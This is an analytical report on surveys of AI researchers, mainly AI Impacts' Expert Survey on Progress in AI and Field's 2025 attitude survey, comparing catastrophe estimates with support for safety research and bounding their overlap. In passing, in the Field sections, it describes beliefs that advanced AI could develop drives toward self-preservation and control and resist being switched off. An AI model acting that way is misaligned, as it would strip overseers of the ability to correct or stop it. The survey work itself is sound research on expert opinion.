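# Support for AI safety practices among researchers who think AI catastrophe unlikely

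## The surveys and what counts as a low estimate

In surveys of artificial-intelligence researchers, most respondents want society to give more priority to research on the risks of AI, yet many respondents think a catastrophe such as human extinction is improbable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 70% wanted more priority for such research, while about four in ten put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction below 5%.

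Both figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. No other survey has asked so many researchers both questions in nearly the same words over so long a period, so most arguments about what AI researchers believe start from it.

### The two questions

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a respondent gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably lasting and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts collects one from nearly every participant in two ways. In the first, participants assume that unaided machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence". They then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g.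 rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The percentage they give to "extremely bad" is their catastrophe estimate.

The second estimate comes near the end of the questionnaire, from one of three direct questions that AI Impacts assigns at random. One asks about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another specifies a mechanism, the "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeats the first with a 100-year limit. None of the three separates literal extinction from disempowerment, as AI Impacts concedes in its methodology *FAQ*, and some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction. A researcher who thinks the death of everyone almost impossible may therefore still answer 10% if she thinks people could permanently lose control of their future.

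The other half of the puzzle is a question about priorities. Its full wording stands in the preprint of the 2023 results, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title as the later journal article. AI safety research, in their definition, is any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" as opposed to improving what the systems can do. It counts only so far as it adds to the risk reduction that better capabilities would bring anyway. Respondents then read four examples:

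- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification for AI, that is, mathematical proof that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

Half of the 2023 respondents also read a fifth example, on methods to find, measure and reduce bias in AI models. Both groups then answered the question "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with the priority it has now, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". The fifth example made no detectable difference (a Welch t-test gave t(1327) = −0.58, p = 0.564), so Grace and colleagues merged the two groups into one of 1,329. This report counts "more" or "much more" as an endorsement, meaning a survey answer in favour of a safety practice, whether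 or not the respondent would give up anything for it. The survey's definition of AI safety research is broad enough to appeal to people with very different worries, so an endorsement is weaker evidence than it would be under a narrower definition.

### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. It received 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022, when 17% of the people it contacted responded. In 2023 it added two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, along with the conference ICLR and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It sent a personal invitation to everyone who had published at one of the six venues in the previous year and whose address it could find. AI Impacts counted 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.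 Each respondent could collect $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity.

Surveying three times as many venues in 2023 does not seem to have changed the results much. Grace and colleagues found that the respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, which makes comparison with earlier rounds safer than the added venues would suggest.

AI Impacts gathered the answers for the newest round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Portfolio also reports that the team thinks the sample probably has too few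 researchers from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers predate the AI incidents of 2026 and that year's public warnings from laboratory staff.

Most questions in these surveys go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, to keep the questionnaire short. This is why some questions have few answers, though critics have sometimes assumed that people skipped the awkward ones. In 2023, 97% of respondents gave an answer on the five kinds of impact, and 95% answered one of the three direct questions. About half received the question on safety research, and nearly all of them must therefore have given at least one catastrophe estimate as well. Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised data public, so anyone can compare the two answers person by person, but the main text of their article reports each answer separately.

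### Where the line falls

How many researchers count as thinking catastrophe unlikely depends on the cutoff for "unlikely" and on which of the four questions is used. The figures below are from Grace and colleagues for 2023, except for the last column, which was calculated by subtraction.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | Gave less than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
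| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 62% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 53% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 49% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 59% |

With a cut-off at 10%, then, the low group is either a clear majority or just under half of the field, and nothing has changed except the wording. (The article's text speaks in one place of estimates "greater than" 10% and elsewhere of "at least" 10%. The preprint's chart has "10% or higher", the reading adopted here. Since people like round numbers, the difference could be several points.)

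In one row of the table, the group asked about extinction through loss of control gave a median of 10%, while the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general gave 5%, even though the first outcome is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. The 2022 respondents also gave a higher median for the narrower question. People were randomly assigned to the questions, so a difference in their beliefs is unlikely to explain the gap. Naming the mechanism probably helped them imagine the event. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question rather than its subject, and here it is large enough to move the typical respondent across a cut-off.

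A cut-off of 5% is easier to justify. Grace and colleagues reported that 58% of answers to the question on long-run impact were at or above that level, which leaves 42% below. The median answer to that question was also 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so a low-probability respondent, one whose estimate is under 5%, is below the median in each of those years. But answers bunch at 5%, so the cut-off puts a person who writes 4% in a different group from a colleague who writes 5% and means much the same. The low-probability group also mixes respondents who think extinction impossible with others who would not be astonished by it. AI Impacts suspects that many entries of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a per cent.

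Most people would set the cutoff much higher, since they call an event unlikely if its chance is less than even. By that standard, the low group includes most of the profession. Portfolio reports that 26% of the 2024 respondents gave a probability of at least 25% on the direct questions, so about three quarters gave a lower one.

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gives some indication of who the low-probability respondents are. In it, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome. The other 52% of the optimists make up about 35% of all participants. Since 42% of all participants gave less than 5%, roughly five in six of them expect AI to turn out well on balance. About one in six think bad outcomes at least as likely as good ones but doubt that the result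 will be as bad as extinction.

The size of the group has also changed over time. On the long-run impact question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the median did not change. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 ICML and NeurIPS authors about the same five outcomes and found a lower median of 2% (cited in Grace and colleagues' review of other surveys), so more than half of that sample would have been low-probability respondents.

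The 2024 results point the other way. On the general question about AI advances, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion shifted less than that suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, 47% of respondents to that question had already given 10% or more, so a shift by a few people in every hundred was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, both popular round numbers. Pooling the three direct questions also shows a small change. According to Portfolio, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% in 2024, compared with about 47% in 2023 if the three rows of that year's table are weighted by their numbers of answers. The share below 5% in 2024 can be no larger than the 49% who gave less than 10%, and is presumably much smaller.

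The 26% who gave at least 25% in 2024 are not comparable with the one in ten participants in the 2023 preprint who put at least 25% on extremely bad outcomes, because the figures come from different kinds of question. The 2024 figure comes from the direct questions, which have always drawn higher answers, while the 2023 figure comes from asking participants to divide 100% among five outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the 2023 results, gives the mean shares as 23% extremely good, 29% good on balance, 21% neutral, 18% bad on balance and 9% extremely bad. The five-outcome question may hold estimates down because every point given to extremely bad outcomes has to come out of another outcome's share.

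### What a change of format can do

The most disturbing evidence on framing comes from outside the series, in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023). Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the risks facing humanity over the next century. They also asked college graduates with no special expertise about extinction from AI, using different formats. Some graduates first read the odds of familiar rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way (a full six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million).

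If AI researchers reacted as strongly to examples of rare events, nearly all of their estimates would fall below any cut-off that anyone has proposed, and the cut-off would no longer separate low estimates from high ones. AI Impacts has given several reasons to doubt that they would. A person whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, will type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers were sincere while the ones near 5% were confused attempts to express a minuscule probability. Also, anyone who thinks about AI risk for long will meet other examples of rare events, so if such examples lowered estimates that much, the respondents who had thought most about AI risk should have the lowest estimates. In the 2023 data, their estimates are similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher.

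The first two replies are good answers to the charge that respondents write "5%" by mistake, but they are weaker against the possibility that respondents have no settled number and construct one on the spot from whatever the question supplies. The AI Impacts data support that possibility. The 2023 survey asked half of its sample, all published AI researchers, for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities, and their answers implied 34 years. Nobody has yet reported asking these researchers the lightning question. The "1 in X" format isn't neutral either, since an example of 1 in 300,000 encourages small answers, just as an empty percentage box may encourage large ones.

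Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally. At a cut-off of 5%, the typical member of every group would count as a low-probability respondent. This is partly because the question covered only extinction by 2100 and left out disempowerment. The samples were also small, with only 15 general specialists, and the confidence interval for the specialists' median reaches 14%. Still, these low estimates do not look like the result of inattention, because Karger and colleagues found minimal convergence between superforecasters and AI experts after months of debate, even though each side had a reason to persuade the other.

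Some researchers have run surveys that didn't involve probabilities. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked authors in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed, based on 327 answers from a target population of 6,323. Those who disagreed are doubters in some sense, but one respondent may take "plausible" to mean 1% and another 30%, so their answers can't be converted into a cut-off.

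### A survey that asked for one worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London went further and rejected AI Impacts' whole approach. They object that it treats researchers as oracles with privileged access to the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways to think about risk. Their own survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They invited 99,516 researchers with papers in four AI-related subject classes on the preprint server arXiv, offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses. The first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices*, came out in March 2025.

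The open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" attracted attention. The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure for existential risk a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative dangers get in AI safety.

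It is a weaker corrective than it looks. The question measures which worry comes to mind first, and a researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance can still name disinformation because it is already here. Portfolio makes the same point when it compares the two surveys. The categories also separate risks that AI Impacts groups together. "Alignment and control" drew another 4.0% of answers and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Adding these to the 3.4% gives a total of at most 8.4%, since any answer filed under more than one heading is counted more than once. That total is still small, though more than double the figure that made the news.

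The two surveys also found broadly similar views on everyday harms. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents about eleven worrying scenarios. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey does show that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, and that this varies with what they expect of the technology. Among those who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not.

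Each team has criticised the other's methods, and they also dispute the response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their London survey, dividing the 7,595 questionnaires started by the number of invitations. AI Impacts puts the London rate at 4%, counting only the 4,260 responses analysed. Counting everyone who began answering, the rates were 7.6% in London and 15% for AI Impacts in 2023. The later AI Impacts round had a rate of 10%, much closer to London's.

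### Objections to the question, and the people who stayed away

When the 2023 results appeared, several researchers complained that the questions had produced the alarming results. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which some researchers doubt. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it might happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the chief threats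 to humanity.

Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies only to the question on long-run impact, since the three direct questions contain no such condition. If the assumption had inflated the estimates, one would expect the question that includes it to draw higher estimates than the others, but it drew the lowest. The two kinds of question differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it does not support his objection. On Van Erven's point, one of the direct questions does name a mechanism, though a vague one, and it drew the highest estimates of all. A more specific question might have satisfied him more without making the headlines any less alarming.

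Grace replied that it matters whether most researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. AI Impacts says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. Neither reply addresses Dietterich's further point that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before giving a number. Grace and colleagues largely accept this point, warning that their participants are experts in AI and not in forecasting.

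Dietterich received an invitation, read the questions and declined, so his estimate is missing from the data. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures understate the size of the group with low estimates.

AI Impacts has checked for this bias in several ways. Its invitation described its subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the end, and those who saw a given question answered it 96% of the time on average, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. About 15% of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering, but they could see at most three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. In the 2022 round, the team varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations and saw no systematic effect on response. It also compared the backgrounds of those who replied and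 those who did not. Women responded at 66% of the general rate and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the general rate and gave higher estimates of catastrophe, so their lower response rate reduces the survey's overall estimates.

AI Impacts checked whether interest in the subject had skewed the results, and this is the most persuasive of the checks. It looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, who were unlikely to have joined out of fear of extinction. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts admits that AI safety enthusiasts may well have replied more readily than others, but their replies do not explain the median.

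That check addresses only one kind of bias, by showing that alarmed researchers are not driving the result. It doesn't account for people such as Dietterich, who have thought about the subject a great deal and dislike the survey, or for indifferent people who never opened the message. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she does not answer requests for work from strangers. She suspects that the survey ends up with junior people and those keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes, which addresses her concern about junior people but not the one about those keen to be heard. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link through which people could explain why they declined. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of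 them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

A stable median also leaves the share of researchers with low estimates uncertain. Suppose that 15% of the people contacted in 2023 answered, and that 42% of them gave estimates below 5%. If the share among those who did not answer were ten percentage points higher, at 52%, then most of the profession would hold estimates below 5%, and so the true median would be below 5% too. With no assumption about the people who did not answer, the low share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Neither extreme is believable, and the checks make values near them even less credible, but none of the checks can exclude a gap of ten points. AI Impacts has suggested an experiment that might: paying some of the invited researchers much more than $50,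 to bring in people who would otherwise not have answered, and seeing whether their answers differ.

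## How many low-probability researchers want more safety research

A simple count of responses to the 2023 survey would show how many of its low-probability respondents want more safety research. About 560 of the 1,329 people who answered the question on safety research should be in this group, enough to estimate the share who want more to within about four percentage points.

Grace and colleagues do not give such a cross-tabulation (a table that splits the answers to one question by the answers the same people gave to another) in their article or its appendices. The appendices split the catastrophe estimates by region, seniority, type of employer and amount of prior thought, but not by the answer on safety research. The public data would allow the count, and in December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with new charts and open-source code. Without that count, only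 the published totals are available, but they rule out more possible answers than one might expect.

### The least overlap the totals allow

In a group of 100 researchers that matched the 2023 results exactly, 70 would want more safety research and 42 would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Even if the other 58 all wanted more safety research, the remaining 12 supporters would have to be among those 42. So at least 12 of the 42, or 29%, want more safety research, and all 42 could.

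The same reasoning works for any pair of totals. If a share s of respondents wants more safety research and a share q falls below the cut-off, at least (s + q − 1)/q of the low group wants more. If s + q is less than 1, the minimum is zero. With a cut-off of 10%, q was 62% in 2023, and the minimum is (0.70 + 0.62 − 1)/0.62, or 52%.

The table applies the formula to each year with usable totals. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which reports that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. The last column is calculated from these figures.

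| Year and question | Low group | Share in low group | Want more safety research | Minimum within low group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, long-run impact | below 10% | 52% | 68% | 38% |
| 2023, long-run impact | below 5% | 42% | 70% | 29% |
| 2023, long-run impact | below 10% | 62% | 70% | 52% |
| 2023, direct questions pooled | below 10% | 53% | 70% | 43% |
| 2024, direct questions pooled | below 10% | 49% | 72% | 43% |
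| 2024, direct questions pooled | below 25% | 74% | 72% | 62% |

The 2024 minimum of 43% is lower than the previous year's 52% because it comes from the direct questions on extinction, which people answer with higher estimates, leaving fewer in the low-probability group. The same questions also gave 43% in 2023. There is no comparable 2024 figure for people below 5%, because the totals in Portfolio's account start at 10%.

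In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. By the same formula, at least 56% of these optimists must have wanted more safety research. Roughly 35% of respondents were optimists who also gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and the minimum for that group is only about one in seven.

The smaller the group of researchers who gave catastrophe a low probability, the smaller the share of it that must have wanted more safety research. In 2023, 30% of researchers did not ask for more, so a group making up 30% or less of the sample could consist entirely of them. If those who entered 0% or 1% make up less than 30% of the sample, all of them could have wanted the same amount of safety research or less. In that case, the totals don't show whether any of these researchers, whose support would be the most surprising, wanted more.

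A narrower safety question establishes less support among researchers who think catastrophe unlikely. Grace and colleagues described a problem raised by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. That total means at least 26% of those who put the chance of catastrophe below 10% must have agreed, but the minimum for those who put it below 5% is zero. Respondents also did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

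### Why random assignment makes the minimum an estimate

The argument about the 100 researchers assumes that both figures describe the same people, but the two groups in the survey were not exactly the same. The 42% is a share of the 2,704 people who answered the question on long-run impact, while the 70% is a share of the 1,329 who received the question on safety research.

Because the safety question was assigned at random, the people who received it should resemble the whole sample, and the share of them below 5% should be close to 42%. With groups of this size, it probably lies between 40% and 44%. At 40% the minimum drops to 25%, and at 44% it rises to 32%. For the 10% cut-off, the same margin of two points either way puts the minimum between 50% and 53%. This inference would fail if respondents had picked their own questions, because people keen on safety might have been more likely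 to choose the safety question.

So at least half of the 2023 respondents who gave less than 10% almost certainly wanted more safety research. This is less certain for AI authors in general, because the 52% has a margin of sampling error of about four points either way, and the authors who didn't reply may differ from those who did.

### Where in the range the answer probably lies

The minimum of 29% and the maximum of 100% are equally unlikely. The minimum would require every researcher who gave 5% or more to want more safety research, including any who think current efforts are sufficient, dislike the research they have seen or would rather spend the money elsewhere. At the maximum, all the less worried researchers would want more safety research, but fewer than half of the more worried ones would.

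If we make the modest assumption that people who think catastrophe more likely are at least as keen on safety research as people who think it less likely, then support in the low group cannot exceed the overall 70%. Support would then be between 29% and 70% among those who put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, and between 52% and 70% among those who put it below 10%. The next table shows what the 2023 totals imply for each low group under different levels of support among everyone else.

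| If this share of the others wants more | Then this share of those below 5% does | And this share of those below 10% does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 52% |
| 90% | 42% | 58% |
| 80% | 56% | 64% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |

Most low-probability respondents want more safety research unless about 85% or more of the others do. For the share of the low-probability group that wants more to be at its minimum of 29%, the correlation between giving 5% or more and wanting more safety research would have to be about 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At a correlation of 0.37, half of the group wants more, and at 0.25 about 57% does. A correlation of 0.77 would be unusually high for any two survey opinions, and especially for these, because respondents' estimates shift with the wording of the question, which limits how closely they can correlate with another answer. A reasonable guess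 is that between half and two thirds of the people below 5% want more safety research, though the raw data could show otherwise.

### Respondents on the wrong side of the line

Even a count from the raw data would put some respondents on the wrong side of the cut-off. A researcher whose considered view is 3% may write 5% because it is a rounder number, and another who would say 8% on reflection may write 2% in a hurry. The 2023 answers suggest that this is common. The share of respondents answering 10% or more was 38% on the question about long-run impact and 47% on the general question about extinction, so at least about nine in every hundred crossed the 10% line between the two questions.

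Errors of this kind make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 50% of true sceptics and 84% of the others want more safety research, which produces the published total of 70%. Suppose also that one in five people recorded below 5% belongs above that threshold, and that an equal number of true sceptics are recorded above it. A cross-tabulation would then show support of 57% in the low group and 79% in the other, a gap of 22 points instead of the true 34.

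If people with low estimates really are less keen on safety research, a cross-tabulation would probably overstate their support and understate how much the estimates matter. The minimum figures avoid this problem only because they apply to anyone who wrote a number below the cut-off, whatever that person believed when writing it.

### Support rose while the median stayed put

The totals over time also suggest that people can want more safety research without giving catastrophe a high probability. The table compares the two opinions, using figures from Grace and colleagues.

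| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Answers to that question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Support grew by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, far more than chance would explain even with such small samples. The typical estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change, but the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Respondents also rated Russell's problem as more important, more valuable to work on and harder than they had in 2016. Researchers may have come to want more safety research because they had become less confident of a very good outcome.

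From 2022 to 2023, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while support for more safety research rose by two points. That rise is well within sampling error, so support probably held steady. The fall is weak evidence that researchers became much less worried, because their answers to similar questions barely changed. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the mean on the general extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2% over the same period, and the mean on the question about loss of control went from 20.5% to 19.4%.

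None of this shows what individual researchers think. Inferring individuals' opinions from their group's totals is a mistake statisticians call the "ecological fallacy". Suppose that 42% of researchers put the probability of catastrophe below 5% in both 2016 and 2023, and that support for more safety research rose from 40% to 55% in this group and from 55% to 81% among the others. This would reproduce the published totals of 49% and 70% with no change in anyone's estimate, yet the more worried researchers' lead in support would have grown from 15 to 26 percentage points. Something unrelated to anyone's catastrophe estimate, such as the growing use of AI in daily life, could have raised support in both groups.

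The median can also hide changes in opinion. It falls on a popular round number, and many people could move from 2% to 4%, or from 10% to 30%, without shifting it. Support is also hard to compare over time, because respondents compare the priority they want with the current one, which can change. A researcher whose ideal level never changed would stop answering "more" once society reached it. Most respondents still answered "more" in 2023 and 2024, which suggests they thought society had not yet reached their ideal level.

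The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. About 20% of the 2,652 researchers they invited took part. Grace and colleagues report that the medians for the other outcomes were 20% for extremely good, 27% for good on balance, 16% for neutral and 10% for bad on balance. AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes both times. The estimates may have dipped and recovered, but differences between the surveys seem more likely to explain the gap, given how much wording matters elsewhere.

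If more than half of researchers put the probability below 5%, as in the 2019 sample, and more than half want more safety research, some researchers must be in both groups. If 68% wanted more, as in 2022, at least 36% of the low-probability researchers would be among them. If 49% did, as in 2016, the totals might not guarantee any overlap.

### A survey that asked about attitudes

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind scepticism about AI risk, using a survey that did not ask for probabilities. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published papers at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers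 of the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the project.

Respondents first said how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short text and rated the statements again. Field based the statements on 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts, using the language model Claude to extract the experts' objections to arguments about AI risk. Several statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

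The table shows how respondents answered five of the nine statements before the reading. Means are on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Agree | Mean, all | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
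| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The formula used for AI Impacts also applies here. If 43% call the risks overstated and 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about them, then at least (0.43 + 0.77 − 1)/0.43, or about 47%, of those who call the risks overstated also think researchers should be concerned. The question on safety work gives a higher minimum. Only 17% agreed that such work often slows progress and wastes time, so even if all of them call the risks overstated, at least 60% of the people who hold that view did not agree. Some of that 60% may have been neutral rather than disagreed.

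Including the safety researchers from the fellowship does not inflate the 47%. Even if all of them thought technical researchers should be concerned and none thought the risks overstated, removing them would reduce the number of concerned respondents and the sample size equally. The least possible overlap would therefore be the same number of people, out of the same number of sceptics.

The small sample is a bigger problem. The 47% has a margin of error of at least fifteen points either way, so the true minimum for a larger population could be near 30%. However, a similar pair of questions in AI Impacts' larger survey gives almost the same result. In 2023, 55% of 671 respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstandings of AI research. Since 70% wanted more safety research, at least 45% of those who blamed misunderstanding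 must have wanted it too. The 2022 figures give 46%.

Both pairs of questions measure something slightly different from the catastrophe estimate. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance may call the risks overstated because colleagues talk of 50%. Someone who says technical researchers "should be concerned" has not asked for more research. Field's results therefore show only that many people who find the alarm excessive still take the subject seriously.

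### Professions and clusters of belief

The professions in Field's sample disagree sharply about how serious the risk is and much less about whether safety work is worthwhile. Safety researchers rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated (mean 1.57), while people in industry leaned towards it (mean 3.57). As a group, industry respondents were the least concerned of the three professions about catastrophe but the most favourable to safety work when asked whether it wastes time. The AI Impacts totals can only suggest this combination.

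That result is less convincing because it comes from so few people. Field describes the sample as 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry professionals, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. No whole numbers of people out of 111 produce those percentages, but 57, 14, 8 and 7 out of 86 do, which suggests that only 86 respondents stated their profession. The safety researchers' means are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7), so they probably come from seven people. The industry means are consistent with 14 people. If three of those 14 had each answered two points higher on whether safety work wastes time, the industry mean would have been 2.29, the same as the academics'. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else on whether the risks are overstated is large enough that similar changes would not remove it, but such a gap is to be expected from people who chose safety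 as a career.

Field also found that the beliefs form two clusters. People who see AI as what the paper calls a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that a misbehaving AI can simply be turned off (mean 3.4), while those who never wanted it built disagreed (mean 1.8).

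Many researchers who call the risks overstated can still want researchers to be concerned, even though the two answers belong to different clusters, because overall agreement with the second is as high as 77%. If the answers were unrelated, 77% of the people who call the risks overstated would want researchers to be concerned. With a correlation of −0.25, about 65% would, and with −0.5, about 53%. They would be a minority of that group only if the negative correlation were stronger than about −0.56. The clusters do make it likely that the true figure is below 77%, which is evidence that researchers' views of the risk are related to their support for safety.

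### Low concern and unfamiliar ideas

Field attributes much of the scepticism to the fact that many experts have never encountered the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. For "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 23% and 58%. More respondents, 47%, were familiar with the alignment problem in general, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.

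People who knew these concepts were less likely to be sceptics. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

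The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Around 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about four people. Safety researchers, who knew the concepts and were worried, make up a good part of any group that size. Worry may also lead people to learn the safety concepts, since those who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the rest, so a sceptic could argue by the same logic that alarm comes from ignorance of how the systems work.

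Field's experiment tested this explanation more directly. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt by Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology, a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. If sceptics simply lacked the arguments, the first three texts should have moved them. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but only 87 people got that far in the survey, and the data were too weak to show that the texts had any effect. Field takes the small shifts as a sign that the two views are robust and hard to revise. But a few minutes' reading may also be too little to make up for unfamiliarity with the literature, so the experiment neither supports nor refutes the explanation.

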